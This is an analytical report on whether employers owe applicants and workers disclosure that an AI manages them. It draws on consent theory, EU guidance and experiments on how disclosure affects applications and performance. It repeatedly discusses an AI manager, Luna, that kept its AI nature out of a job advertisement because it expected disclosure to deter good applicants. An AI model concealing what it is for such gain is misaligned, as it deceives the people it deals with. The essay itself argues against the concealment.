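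An adult who can do a shop job can nearly always decide whether to take one, so capacity is rarely in doubt. Information depends on what the employer tells her about the pay, the hours, the work and the person or program she will answer to. Understanding is harder. If page 31 of a welcome pack mentions that "people operations are delivered through an agentic platform", the employer has disclosed the AI manager, but hardly any new shop assistant would realise from it that she has one. Freedom to refuse depends on what happens to her if she says no.

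Philosophers disagree about how much a person must understand to consent. On the standard view, as Millum and Bromwich describe it in *Informed Consent*, doctors and researchers must disclose certain facts because consent is valid only if the person understands them. People in clinical trials often fail to grasp that a treatment is experimental, so on this view many of them never validly consented. Lazenby and Gabriel (2017), in *Permissible Secrets*, think it is enough to communicate the facts reasonably, without making them excessively complicated, even if the other person doesn't believe them. "You will report to Luna, which is an AI program" would pass their test, but the welcome pack would fail both their test and the standard one.

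### What the worker has agreed to

Suppose a woman accepts a shop job after a telephone interview with her future manager, an AI she takes for human. Her mistake doesn't affect the wage or the tasks. She agreed to stock shelves at an hourly rate, and the legal employer owes her that rate for every hour she works. An employer that hid the AI could not use her defective consent as an excuse not to pay her.

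It is more doubtful that a worker can consent to the relationship with a manager they take for human. Many people expect a manager to teach them the trade, make occasional exceptions and recommend them later. After an automated system took over scheduling, a crew member at a restaurant or shop chain told Lee and colleagues, "I miss the connections I had with managers or even other workers". According to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), people also consistently feel that they have lower standing under an algorithm than under a human manager, because they take being managed by one as a sign that their work is simple. Some of the evidence comes from live sessions with a manager based on GPT-3, which is now a very old model. A better model might give better feedback, but people could still feel that their employer thought a program was good enough for them.

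Mistaking an AI manager for a human may do the most harm in monitoring. A new employee sees a camera above the till and assumes that a busy manager looks at the recording only after a theft. An AI manager could review every hour of it. She did not object to the camera, but she assumed that a human with limited attention would check it, so she misjudged how closely her manager would watch her.

Chadha's *Conditional Consent* distinguishes two ways of attaching conditions to consent. Someone can limit its scope, giving up some rights and keeping others, or she can make the whole consent depend on a condition, so that she gives up nothing if the condition fails. A worker who would have taken the job anyway, but refused the constant monitoring, has a complaint about scope. One who would never have taken orders from an AI has a complaint about the whole agreement. But neither stated a condition,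 because neither knew she needed to. Whether their unspoken objections count depends on whether the employer should have told them the manager was an AI.

### Facts an employer hides because they matter

According to the materiality argument, an employer has a reason to tell applicants facts that could change their decision, because they need those facts to decide properly. An employer that leaves a fact out of a job advertisement because it would put applicants off has conceded that they care about it, and can hardly claim it was too trivial to mention. The argument closely fits Luna's stated reason for staying silent, which was that good applicants would be deterred.

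The argument relies on what the employer believed, which may be false. If no applicant would have minded an AI manager, telling them would not have changed anyone's choice. Lazenby and Gabriel, who write about consent to sex, would still fault the employer for taking the risk. In one of their examples, a married person has a duty to tell a new partner about the marriage even if the partner turns out not to care.

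A company that has never thought about how applicants would react has not hidden anything on purpose, so the materiality argument does not apply to it. Lazenby and Gabriel would still hold it responsible for what it could reasonably have foreseen. A company that uses a program with a human voice to phone strangers about work could foresee that some of them would want to know they were talking to a program.

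Employers might reply that disclosure would deter applicants for bad reasons. Applicants might imagine an AI that times their toilet breaks, when the real one is patient and assigns shifts fairly, and some would no doubt turn down a job they would have liked. But the employer could correct this mistake by describing how the AI manages people. The employer is also badly placed to judge which worries are foolish, since it gains a recruit whenever it dismisses a worry.

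### A manager's race or religion

Some applicants would also turn down a job if they learned that the manager was Black or Muslim. An employer in a bigoted town may know this and leave the manager's photograph off its website for that reason. By the materiality argument, the employer has conceded that the fact matters to applicants and has a reason to tell them. Almost nobody would accept that employers owe applicants this information, so the fact that something would deter applicants cannot be enough to require its disclosure.

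The obvious fix is to discount prejudiced preferences. This gives the right answer here, but an employer could reply that disliking AI managers is also a prejudice, and might sincerely believe so if its AI had a good record. The duty would also depend on applicants' motives, which an employer can't know when it writes the advertisement.

A better repair is to ask whether the fact changes the job, though that isn't enough either. A manager's religion has no bearing on how well she writes a rota, whereas an AI manager may watch several cameras at once, lose track of its own handbook, or go offline and leave the staff unable to sell anything. But a human manager about to start cancer treatment may be away for months while someone else runs the shop. That changes the job a good deal, and applicants still have no right to know about her illness.

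Lazenby and Gabriel hold that a person has a claim to be told a fact if it is a deal-breaker for her, the other party knows this or is to blame for not knowing it, she has not waived the claim, and the other party has no sufficiently strong interest in keeping the fact from scrutiny. They imagine Joseph, a mixed-race man in the United States in 1900 who passes as white and sleeps with a woman who would have refused him if she had known. Joseph could lose his job and face violence if exposed, so she has no claim to be told. They also say that the patients of a gay surgeon in a homophobic community have no right to choose a surgeon based on sexuality.

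The Muslim manager and the manager with cancer are protected for the same reason. That reason doesn't apply to Luna, which has no family to threaten and no career that exposure would end. If someone showed that an AI system had a comparable interest in privacy, this part of the argument would need to be reconsidered. Andon Labs has an interest in filling its vacancies, but a duty to inform people would bind almost no one if it stopped applying whenever informing them was bad for business.

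The case for letting an employer stay silent seems to have a gap when the manager doesn't need protection, either because she is open about her religion or because hardly anyone in town is prejudiced. Lazenby and Gabriel suspect that the right to keep a secret depends on how strong people's interest in privacy is in general, which would cover the open manager. They also allow that the right might lapse in a society where nobody needed it. But in a town with one bigot, his objection would be idiosyncratic. In another of their examples, a woman would not have slept with a man if she had known he went to a private school. He could not have guessed that it mattered, and by not asking, she gave up any claim to know. So an employer may stay silent to protect the manager where prejudice is common, and may also do so where it is rare, because nobody would expect her religion to matter.

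It seems best to require disclosure of a fact about a manager only when it changes the working relationship and nobody has a strong personal interest in keeping it private. Without the first condition, an employer in a town where many people care about astrology would have to announce its managers' star signs, and without the second, it would have to announce a manager's cancer treatment. The fact that a manager is an AI meets both conditions. A human manager who uses a speech-generating device after throat surgery does not have to explain her voice to applicants, even if some of them suspect she is an AI, because a person is still managing them.

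On Lazenby and Gabriel's account, someone who doesn't ask about a fact, like the woman who never asked about schools, waives her claim to it only if the other party could not reasonably be expected to see it as important. An employer that keeps quiet about an AI manager because it expects applicants to drop out already knows the fact is important, so an applicant who never asks has not waived her claim. They add that people should disclose more than usual while a practice is new and expectations are unsettled, which is true of AI managers now. Workers also cannot always find out by checking. On the errand marketplace that *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* examined, the poster-type field read "human" for 300 of 303 listings, including every one that arrived through a programming interface.

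Lazenby and Gabriel think their account of sexual consent translates easily into other contexts. This seems right for the structure of the duty, but the seriousness of breaking it doesn't carry over to jobs. Sex without valid consent is among the gravest wrongs, and letting someone take a shop job without knowing that the boss is an AI is far less serious.

### When refusing is expensive

All this assumes that the applicant can say no. If she badly needs the work, she can't, so disclosure may add little to her consent. It may even leave her worse off, because the company can later point out that she knew the manager was an AI.

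European data-protection regulators share much of this scepticism. EU law defines consent to the use of personal data as "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous". In *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020), the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, explains why employees' consent is rarely freely given. A worker whose employer asks her to agree to cameras, or to fill out assessment forms, probably cannot refuse without fearing the consequences. The Board therefore considers it "problematic" for employers to rely on the consent of "current or future employees", which seems to include applicants. Its predecessor, WP29, had also concluded that employees can seldom give, refuse or withdraw consent freely.

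The Board makes an exception where refusing has no adverse consequences. In its example, a crew films part of an office, and anyone who doesn't want to appear gets an equivalent desk elsewhere in the building until the crew has gone. Greece's regulator is stricter and held that consent in employment cannot be regarded as freely given, according to JD Supra's *The Hellenic DPA has issued an opinion regarding the appropriate legal basis*. The law firm Blake Morgan describes a €150,000 fine in Greece for wrongly relying on staff consent.

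These regulators' guidance covers consent to processing personal data, and nobody concludes from it that European employment contracts are void. But if workers can't freely agree to be filmed, they can't freely agree to have an AI monitor them through the camera either. The Board says employers should mostly rely on a legal ground other than consent, and that even valid consent would not excuse collecting data unfairly or unnecessarily. Because workers' consent is weak, there is reason to put duties directly on the employer, and these can include telling workers about an AI manager.

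Even an optional system can be hard to refuse. Chowdhary, Suh and colleagues (2023), in *Can Workers Meaningfully Consent to Workplace Wellbeing Technologies?*, showed 15 people an invented app called Amellio, which would collect data from a work device and a wearable sensor and give workers insights into their wellbeing. Using it would be optional, though managers would encourage it. The discussions showed how employers' power over workers could make their consent "meaningless". To consent meaningfully, participants wanted changes to the technology and to workplace policy, so better information alone would not have satisfied them. The group included software developers, researchers and designers, who can probably change jobs more easily than shop assistants.

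Even so, a worker who can't refuse an AI manager benefits from knowing that she has one. She can keep copies of its messages, ask for a human contact before she signs, complain to the company about a particular decision, or look for another job while keeping this one.

Workers can also pool what they know. A paper from the Roosevelt Institute, a US think tank, argues that disclosure to one worker gives her only some insight into how a system judged her, while ten thousand workers asking together could reveal a pattern for a union to bargain over. This is less helpful in a shop with a handful of staff and probably no union. The paper also notes that US labour law does not clearly oblige employers to bargain over management by algorithm.

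Vredenburgh (2022) argues in *Freedom at work* that explanations have value apart from their usefulness, because they help people work out how they relate to the institutions that take up much of their lives. An employee who has spent months trying to get her manager to like her would want to know that the manager was a program, even if she could do nothing about it.

The worry that a company will say "you knew" remains, and it is the strongest part of the objection. The Roosevelt Institute makes a similar complaint about California's new rules on automated decisions. It says notice will most likely come during onboarding, when workers are least able to weigh the terms or reject them, which produces "a record of formal consent" without the information real consent needs. Employers could avoid this by treating a worker's signature on the notice as proof that she received it, not as agreement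 to whatever the AI later does.

### When an AI replaces a human manager

Many workers will already have their jobs when an AI starts managing them. In all five management cases that Lee and colleagues studied, the employer had brought in a system that replaced or limited something people used to do by hand.

Suppose Ruth, who manages a garden centre, hires Dana in January. Ruth writes the rota and lets Dana leave at three on Wednesdays to drive her father to dialysis. Ruth checks the camera footage only when stock goes missing. In July the company moves Ruth to another branch and gives her work to an AI agent named Robin, which will write the rota, review all the footage and recommend warnings. Robin's first email to the staff begins, "Hi all, I'm taking over from Ruth."

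Dana has more reason than any applicant to think Robin is human, because Robin's predecessor was human. The email is true, but it encourages her mistake, and the company should have foreseen that.

Dana's agreement in January probably covers a change of manager. If the company had replaced Ruth with a man called Robin, nobody would have asked Dana's permission, and her wage and tasks are the same under the AI. But the monitoring has changed. She accepted cameras that Ruth checked after a theft, and it's a stretch to say this covered a review of everything she does. In Chadha's terms, the new monitoring falls outside the scope of her consent. If Dana had told Ruth in January that she would take the job only if she reported to a person, and Ruth had accepted this, Dana's whole consent would have depended on having a human manager.

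The company should tell Dana that Robin is an AI, which decisions it makes without a human, and what it does with the footage. The company should also confirm that her legal employer has not changed and say whether her Wednesday arrangement still stands, since Ruth may never have written it down. Dana also needs the name of a human who can make exceptions for needs such as dialysis, not just one who enforces the schedule. One worker in Lee and colleagues' interviews described the scheduling system as being "like a new manager", with a human who came in once a week to check that staff were following it.

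Dana should learn all this before Robin takes over. A sensible minimum is the notice she would have to give if she resigned, so that she could leave before the change. If she has no notice period, a few weeks would let her talk to Ruth while Ruth is still in the building. A paragraph in January's welcome pack would not be enough, because Dana had a human manager then and no reason to think about it. On the Roosevelt Institute's reading, though, California's rules let a single notice cover a system's future uses even if its purpose changes.

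The company doesn't need Dana's fresh agreement merely to put Robin in Ruth's place, unless it promised her a human manager. It does have reason to seek her agreement to the closer monitoring, but by July she could lose her job for refusing, so a yes would mean little. The Board's film crew suggests a test. If the company can let her keep reporting to a human, or keep her out of the new monitoring, with the same pay and hours, it should ask her and accept a no. If it can't, it shouldn't ask for a signature and treat it as consent. It should tell her plainly what is changing, justify the monitoring on other grounds or drop it, and give her a way to object. It also shouldn't treat her turning up for work the next Monday as agreement.

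If the company tells her only in September, she may already have agreed to things because she thought Robin was a person. Perhaps she gave up her Saturdays as a favour to a new manager who seemed to be struggling, or said more about her father's illness than she would have told a program. The company can't undo what she confided, but it can delete the messages it doesn't need. It should also let her have her Saturdays back without giving a reason.

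## How telling applicants affects who applies

Luna left the fact that it was an AI out of the job advertisement because it expected good applicants to drop out if they knew. This would be a deterrence effect, meaning that disclosing the use of AI reduces applications or changes who applies. Researchers have tested for this effect in several experiments, most of them with people seeking real jobs. The results range from a fall in applications of about a quarter to no clear change.

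Surveys suggest a much larger effect. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, about two-thirds of Americans said they would not want to apply to an employer that uses AI to help make hiring decisions (cited in Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026, *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*). Greenhouse, a company that sells hiring software, published a survey in May 2026 of US candidates who had faced AI evaluation. In it, 70% said they had not clearly heard about the AI beforehand, and 38% said they had walked away from a hiring process. These are self-reports, and Greenhouse has a commercial interest in how employers use AI. If the 70% is even roughly right, many applicants are in the same position as Luna's. People who tell a pollster they would refuse to apply may still do so when they see a job they want, so the experiments are a better guide.

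### Emails that mention AI

*AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation* reports a field experiment with 4,562 jobseekers. Participation was about a quarter lower when they learned that an AI had matched them to a job than when they were told that a human had, or were told nothing about the source.

An earlier version, *Behavioral Responses to Algorithmic Matching* (Bana and Boudreau, 2023), explains how the experiment worked. Students at a US university who used an online platform to find short paid projects got an email recommending one of eight jobs. The researchers randomly varied whether the email credited the recommendation to an AI matching algorithm, credited it to the employer, or gave no source. Both attributions were true, because employers had chosen keywords and a program had searched LinkedIn profiles for those keywords.

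About 8.2% of students clicked through to the job. Mentioning AI lowered this by 2.3 percentage points, or 28%. Among students who opened the email, about 20% clicked, and mentioning AI lowered that by 6.1 percentage points.

Crediting the employer made almost no difference compared with giving no source. The simplest explanation is that students given no source assumed a person had picked them. If applicants for shop jobs think the same way, an advertisement that doesn't mention an AI manager will leave many of them expecting a human one. But a student reading "we recommend you for this role" has more reason to wonder who "we" are than someone skimming a job advertisement.

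The students might have clicked less for at least two reasons: they dislike algorithms, or they reasoned that an algorithm can email thousands of people at no cost, so a recommendation from one means more competition. How long the deterrence lasts may depend on the reason. Dislike may fade as people get used to AI, but if AI really does bring in more competitors, applicants will still have reason to expect them. The 2023 version found a larger drop among students outside science and engineering, which suggests dislike or unfamiliarity, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. The later version emphasizes expectations about competition and the quality of the match, and finds these patterns strongest among students with technical backgrounds.

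A click is a weak measure of interest in a job because it takes almost no effort. The clicks that disappeared may have come mostly from students who would never have finished an application. The AI in this experiment also only picked whom to email and did not interview anyone.

Keppeler's *No Thanks, Dear AI!* (2023) describes a preregistered field experiment (one with its analysis fixed in advance) with 2,000 job candidates. A public organisation contacted the candidates first, and those who learned that it had used AI showed significantly less interest in its offer. Like the students, the candidates had not sought this job, so they had little to lose by ignoring the message.

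### Men, women and AI assessors

Deterrence can also change who applies. Irlenbusch, Rau and Rilke (2026), in *Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency*, ran an online experiment with 1,191 people in the UK. Participants added up two-digit numbers under a time limit, then wrote a short application describing their motivation, their strategy and how well they thought they had done. They could apply and get £16 if their application ranked first of four and nothing otherwise, or decline and take a guaranteed £4.

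Everyone made this choice four times, once for each way of scoring the applications: by a human, by a human who had seen scores from GPT-4o (an OpenAI model), by GPT-4o given the human's scores, and by GPT-4o alone.

| Who scored the applications | Men who applied | Women who applied |
|---|---|---|
| A human | 33.1% | 33.4% |
| A human, with GPT-4o's advice | 32.4% | 31.0% |
| GPT-4o, with a human's advice | 31.0% | 29.8% |
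| GPT-4o alone | 30.0% | 28.8% |

Replacing a human with GPT-4o alone modestly reduced the application rate, by 3.2 percentage points among men and 4.6 among women. One in four applications came first, so an average participant could expect £4 whether they applied or declined, and even a slight distaste for AI would be enough to change their mind. Participants also saw all four arrangements, which invites comparison, whereas a real applicant usually sees one.

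Most of the people who dropped out had avoided competition in an earlier part of the experiment. Women in this group got the highest scores of any group from GPT-4o alone, but they underestimated their chances and applied least often. Competitive men kept applying regardless of who did the scoring, and under human scoring, those who applied had worse chances than those who held back. An employer that counted only the number of lost applicants would not see that they included some of its strongest.

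In a real hiring round, the effect on women was the opposite. Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci (2024), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?*, advertised a web developer job in the United States and invited all 726 people who expressed interest to type answers to five questions in an online interview. The invitation told some that their answers would be "evaluated by Artificial Intelligence (AI) software" and others that "our in-person hiring team" would evaluate them. The questions and the screen were otherwise the same.

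With human evaluation, 51.6% of women and 60.4% of men finished the interview. With AI evaluation, completion was about 18 percentage points higher among women and about 13 points lower among men. The overall completion rate was 58.3% with human evaluation and 52.5% with AI evaluation, a difference that could easily be chance. Women made up 22% of those who finished with human evaluation and 29% with AI evaluation, but that difference was not statistically significant either.

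A separate survey of 129 people working in US technology jobs suggests why. Women expected more bias against them from a human evaluator than from an AI, while men expected about the same from both. So a woman applying for a job in a mostly male field may welcome an AI assessor because she expects it to be less biased. The participants in the UK experiment were adding up numbers, so they had less reason to fear that a human would think women couldn't do the task. Concealing their gender from the evaluators made no difference to whether they applied.

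A larger experiment by some of the same researchers found that the evaluator had little effect. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, recruited 3,296 applicants for three technology jobs. Some only had to click a link to confirm they were still interested, and 85% did. The share who took part was 68% among those invited to a live Zoom interview and 40% among those asked to record answers alone.

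Some applicants asked to record an interview were told that an AI would assess them, and others that the hiring team would. Telling them about the AI lowered completion by three percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Asking for video rather than audio lowered it by six points. Having to talk to a screen put off far more people than knowing that software would assess them. Women were about five points less likely than men to complete a recorded interview, so the gains among women in the web developer experiment did not carry over to this format.

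### An interviewer that identifies itself

Luna talked to applicants, but no AI did so in these experiments. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports a trial in which one did, for customer service jobs in the Philippines. The recruitment firm PSG Global Solutions randomly assigned 67,056 eligible applications to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent called Anna AI, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made every hiring decision.

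Anna AI told applicants at the start of the call that it was an AI and that a human recruiter would review and evaluate the interview and make the decision. The invitation did not mention that an AI would call. Its text was the same whether the caller would be a human or the AI, and it opened with a recruiter introducing themselves by name. Applicants assigned to the AI therefore found out that it was an AI only once they were on the phone. This was earlier than some of Luna's applicants found out, but later than if the advertisement had stated it.

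About 5% of applicants ended the interview because, they said, they did not want to talk to an AI, and technical failures affected another 7%. Applicants were also disengaged in 12% of AI interviews, compared with 7% of human ones, and unavailable in 14%, compared with 9%. Some of them may have lost interest, without saying so, when they heard that the caller was an AI, but there are other possible explanations, such as a call at a bad time.

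Even with these losses, applicants assigned to the AI were more likely than those assigned to a human to receive an offer (9.73% compared with 8.70%, a relative increase of 12%), to start work (6.62% compared with 5.63%) and to still be employed after a month (5.42% compared with 4.62%). Applicants accepted 92.1% of offers after an AI interview and 93.6% after a human one, a difference too small to be confident about. A later version, Jabarian and Henkel (2026), adds that the productivity of the people hired did not decline.

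These gains can't be credited to the disclosure, because the AI's interviews also differed from the human recruiters' in other ways. The AI covered more topics per interview, and recruiters gave its interviews higher scores. No group spoke to an AI that didn't identify itself, so the trial does not show how disclosure affected the number of people who stayed on the line. It does show that an employer can have its AI interviewer identify itself to tens of thousands of people and still fill its jobs. PSG supplied the data but had no say in the analysis, and Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post there after the study ended.

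*Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher dropout rate. A hiring platform, micro1, received 34,493 applications for a junior software job and required a random group of applicants to complete an AI interview. About 75% of them never did. Two of the researchers work at micro1, so they had no obvious motive to exaggerate the dropout rate. But the experiment did not vary what applicants knew about the AI, and many might also have skipped a human interview of the same length, 30 to 40 minutes. Five months later, 16% of those who skipped the interview reported a new job on LinkedIn, compared with 21% of those who took it and failed, which suggests that many of the dropouts were not looking very hard.

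### What applicants reveal by choosing

In the group that could choose, 78% of applicants in the Philippines picked the AI. The share was 69% among people who came to a recruitment centre in person and 82% among those who applied remotely. The overall figure is the most encouraging one for an employer worried about disclosure, because these applicants knew about the AI before the interview and still preferred it.

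Applicants who chose the AI interviewer may have done so more for its speed than because it was an AI. Applicants could talk to Anna AI at any time, including straight after the invitation, while a human recruiter had to find a free slot. Remote applicants who did not choose in time got a call from the AI, which explained the process and asked them to decide, so to choose a human they had to turn down an interviewer who was already on the phone. Even among survey respondents who expected AI to be bad for them at work, 65% chose the AI interviewer, but that survey reached fewer than 200 people in the choice group.

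Applicants who chose the AI also scored slightly lower on the firm's tests than those who chose a human. They scored 3.14 out of 6 for language, compared with 3.37, and 47.5 out of 100 for analytical skills, compared with 49.8. A recruiter who noticed this could start to hold the choice against applicants.

Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* summarises a model of this problem by Brian Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi, based on the same trial. If the employer ignores which interviewer applicants choose, applicants gain and the employer loses, because applicants pick whichever interviewer makes them look better. If the employer considers the choice without telling applicants, it hires more accurately, and weaker applicants do worse. If applicants know that the employer considers their choice, weaker applicants still do worse than they would if the employer assigned interviewers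 at random.

So an employer that discloses its AI interviewer and offers a human one instead may unintentionally turn the applicant's choice into a test. It could hide that choice from whoever makes the hiring decision. In the Philippine trial, recruiters reviewing remote AI interviews could not see whether the applicant had chosen the AI or been assigned to it. Recruiters at the centres knew, because they had asked applicants which interviewer they wanted.

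### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from when people learn about the AI. The students and the public employer's candidates got an unexpected message and could ignore it without losing anything. The applicants in the Philippines had already applied, arranged an interview and answered the phone, and hanging up would have wasted that effort. On the phone, 5% broke off the call, but the same sentence in the advertisement could have put off a much larger share. Luna's reason for keeping the fact out of the listing, that people would leave before reading about the role, is consistent with this pattern.

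Local circumstances matter too. The Philippine jobs paid about $280 to $435 a month, when the minimum wage was $125 to $260 depending on the area. Applicants often applied to several recruitment firms at once and took the first good offer. In the survey, more of them expected AI to affect them positively at work (47%) than negatively (19%). An American who has read about AI replacing shop staff may feel differently about a call from Anna AI.

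People also care who makes the decision. Wang and colleagues showed 1,919 US jobseekers pairs of imaginary hiring systems and asked which one they would rather face. The systems varied in who decided, how often they wrongly rejected qualified people, and whether applicants could appeal, ask for a human from the start, or get an explanation. Having a human decide, instead of the AI alone, raised the chance that someone chose a system by about 27 percentage points. Cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% raised it by 28.5 points, and a right to have a human review a rejection raised it by about 16. The jobseekers couldn't refuse both systems, and the choice was hypothetical, so the study doesn't show how many people would apply. But it suggests that Anna AI's second sentence, that a human would decide, helped a good deal to keep people on the line.

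Other evidence supports this. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment, describes two studies in which applicants thought better of the organisation when a human manager's review followed a rejection by an AI. In the UK experiment, leaving the final score to a human almost restored men's application rate, though women's stayed a little lower. The main exception was the women in the web developer experiment, who were keener when no human was mentioned.

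The wording of a disclosure may also change what people infer about their chances. To find out why recorded interviews put people off, Avery and colleagues (2026) asked 606 people with suitable skills to imagine an invitation to either a recorded or a live interview. They guessed that the employer had invited 35% of applicants to the recorded interview and 21% to the live one, and they rated the recorded one as less fair. Their comfort with technology did not clearly predict whether they would take part. The researchers then told them what share of applicants the employer had invited. On a scale from 0 to 10, people rated their likelihood of completing the interview at 8.5 when the share was 3% and at 6.5 when it was 75%.

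An employer that interviews only a few people could write to each of them, "You are one of 12 people we are interviewing. An AI will call you first, and Leah will decide." This may ease their worry about competition, and it tells them who decides. An employer whose AI calls everyone who applies can't honestly write the first sentence.

The experiments also compare different things:

| Study | What the AI did | What the comparison group heard |
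|---|---|---|
| Bana and Boudreau | Matched students to short projects | Nothing about the source, or that the employer picked them |
| *No Thanks, Dear AI!* | Helped a public employer recruit | Nothing about AI |
| Irlenbusch and colleagues | Scored written applications | A human would score them |
| Avery and colleagues (2024) | Scored typed interview answers | A hiring team would score them |
| Avery and colleagues (2026) | Scored recorded interview answers | A hiring team would score them |
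| Jabarian and Henkel | Interviewed applicants by phone | They spoke to a human interviewer |
| Aka and colleagues | Interviewed applicants online | They had no AI interview |

Only the first two studies compare disclosing AI with saying nothing about it. The others compare an AI with a human or with no interview. No study here compares an AI interviewer that says it is an AI with one that doesn't, which was the choice Luna had on the phone.

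None of them tests an AI boss either. The applicants in the Philippines would spend 10 to 20 minutes with Anna AI and then work for people. Someone who dislikes AI might put up with that to get a job but still refuse to take orders from an AI for a year. Disclosure could therefore deter considerably more applicants from a job like those at Andon Market. The effect could also be smaller among people like the computer science students who applied there out of curiosity. Luna's forecast was a reasonable guess about the direction of the effect, but nobody has measured its size.

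### Whether silence gets an employer more staff

If telling applicants about the AI deters a fairly large number of them, an employer that doesn't tell them will get more applicants, but some of the people it hires may quit when they find out. Whether it ends up with more staff depends on whether disclosure would have deterred more people than later quit.

Suppose a chain of shops, all with AI managers, is short of staff and hires every suitable applicant. If its advertisements don't mention the AI managers, 200 people apply and it hires the 20 who are suitable. If the advertisements do mention them, applications fall by a quarter, roughly as they did in the student experiment. Then 150 people apply and it hires the 15 who are suitable.

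The 20 people hired without being told soon learn that their manager is an AI. If three of them quit over it, the chain keeps 17 workers, two more than if it had told applicants. It breaks even if five quit, or 25%, the same as the share whom disclosure deterred. If more than five quit, it ends up with fewer workers than if it had told applicants.

If an employer doesn't tell applicants that the AI is an AI, it hires *H* people, and a share *q* of them quit when they find out, leaving *H*(1 − *q*). If telling applicants would deter a share *d* of the suitable ones, the employer would instead have *H*(1 − *d*) staff. Not telling them therefore leaves it with more staff only if *q* is smaller than *d*. If disclosure mainly deters people the employer would have rejected anyway, *d*, and therefore the break-even quit rate, is smaller than the fall in applications.

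People who quit also cost the chain money. Suppose a worker who stays is worth $3,000 over the year after wages, and one who quits costs $1,500 in training and uncovered shifts. Disclosure then yields 15 × $3,000, or $45,000. Silence yields the same on average if one in six of the 20 hires quits, because those who stay bring in $50,000 and those who leave cost $5,000. Including the cost of quitting therefore lowers the break-even rate from 25% to about 17%. The formula for this rate is *dV*/(*V* + *C*), where *V* is the value of a worker who stays and *C* is the cost of one who quits.

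The two rates are also connected, because the people who would be deterred by disclosure are the most likely to quit. If all five of them quit as soon as they found out, the chain would have the same 15 staff as under disclosure, plus the cost of hiring and losing the other five. Not telling applicants adds staff only if some people who would have turned the job down stay after they find out. Some will stay because they have found that they like working for an AI. Others will stay because they have given up another job and need the wages, and the employer deserves no credit for keeping them.

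Unlike the chain, a single shop often has enough applicants. Suppose a shop like Andon Market has three vacancies and 12 suitable applicants, and disclosure deters three of the 12. It can still fill every vacancy from the other nine, but with less choice. If it could rank applicants perfectly, and those deterred were no better or worse than the rest, its three hires would on average be at the 80th percentile of suitable people instead of about the 85th. That is a small loss, and a single resignation could easily do the shop more harm.

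No experiment on applicants has measured *q* for an AI manager. The 5% refusal rate for Anna AI is a poor substitute because refusing meant giving up a phone call rather than a wage. An employer could measure *d* fairly easily by mentioning the AI manager in a random half of its advertisements and telling the other applicants before they accept an offer. Measuring *q* the same way would mean letting people start work without knowing that their manager is an AI.

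## How telling workers affects those already supervised by AI

A lender in Asia told some employees the truth about who was assessing them and lied to others, so some did not know it was an AI. Tong, Jia and colleagues (2021), who call the lender Omega Corp, analysed the results in *The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback*. The lender measured how well employees worked, but not how many quit.

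The lies were needed to separate how well an AI manages from how workers react to being told about it. Suppose a shop replaces its human manager with an AI, tells the staff, and sales fall by 5%. The AI may be a worse manager, or it may be a better one whose staff work less well because they dislike having an AI boss. Comparing this shop with one that kept its human manager can't separate the two explanations. An experiment has to vary who supervises people and, independently, who they think supervises them, which means lying to some of them.

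### Feedback at a debt-collection call centre

The experiment covered 265 recent recruits, most of them about 20 years old, who phoned people with overdue loans. Each made 100 calls a day for a month. Either an AI system or an experienced manager checked five of each employee's calls every day, and the employee got an email that pointed out mistakes and suggested better wording. The email credited the feedback either to a manager in the quality control department or to the department's AI system. Omega Corp chose at random which source to name, so the email named the wrong one for about half of the employees.

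| Who wrote the feedback | Who the email said wrote it | Employees | Average collected per day (local currency) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 64 | 11,212 |
| AI | A manager | 69 | 11,882 |
| A manager | AI | 66 | 9,994 |
| A manager | A manager | 66 | 10,489 |

Employees who got the AI's feedback collected 12.9% more than those who got a manager's. Employees whose emails named the AI collected 5.4% less than those whose emails named a manager. Tong and colleagues call these the deployment effect and the disclosure effect.

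The AI's feedback was more thorough, pointing out about 24 mistakes per email compared with the managers' 11. But in a survey afterwards, employees whose emails named the AI as the source trusted the feedback less and worried more about AI replacing them. They also seem to have learned less. Among employees who got the AI's feedback, those who thought a manager had written it corrected about 18 mistakes over the month, while those who knew it came from the AI corrected 14.

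On these figures, a company that switched from human to AI feedback would have gained 6.9% if it told workers and 13.3% if it kept the switch secret. Telling workers would have roughly halved the gain, but the company would still have been better off than with human managers.

The AI was a speech-analysis system that predates today's language models, and neither it nor the managers in the experiment could promote or dismiss anyone. An AI manager with Luna's powers might worry people more. The experiment also had no group that wasn't told who wrote the feedback, so the 5.4% is the difference between naming an AI and naming a human. The effect of saying nothing would depend on what employees assumed.

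### Cooperating with a bot

Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (2019), had already used the same design with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In this game, two players do better if both cooperate than if both cheat, but each is tempted to cheat in each round. The researchers paired 698 people with either a human or a learning algorithm for at least 50 rounds and told about half of them the truth about their partner.

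The algorithm was better than humans at keeping people cooperative, but only while they thought it was human. Telling people it was an algorithm lowered cooperation by about ten percentage points, which cancelled its advantage, and they did not overcome this bias over the 50 rounds. Telling another 190 people that they would do better if they treated the algorithm as a human made no difference.

Players in this game have equal power, so it models working alongside an AI better than working under one. The distrust also appeared with a later generation of bots, in a study of conversational AI led by Fabian Dvorak and covered in PsyPost's *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (2026).

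### Finding out from someone else

People who use AI in their own work also have to decide whether to say so. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which people who disclosed using AI lost trust. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor graded with AI, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less after learning that they used AI (Ober, 2025, *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*). Adding that a human had reviewed the AI's output did not prevent the loss. But trust fell further when a third party exposed the AI use. In *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less*, Schilke and Reimann conclude that being upfront may be the better policy.

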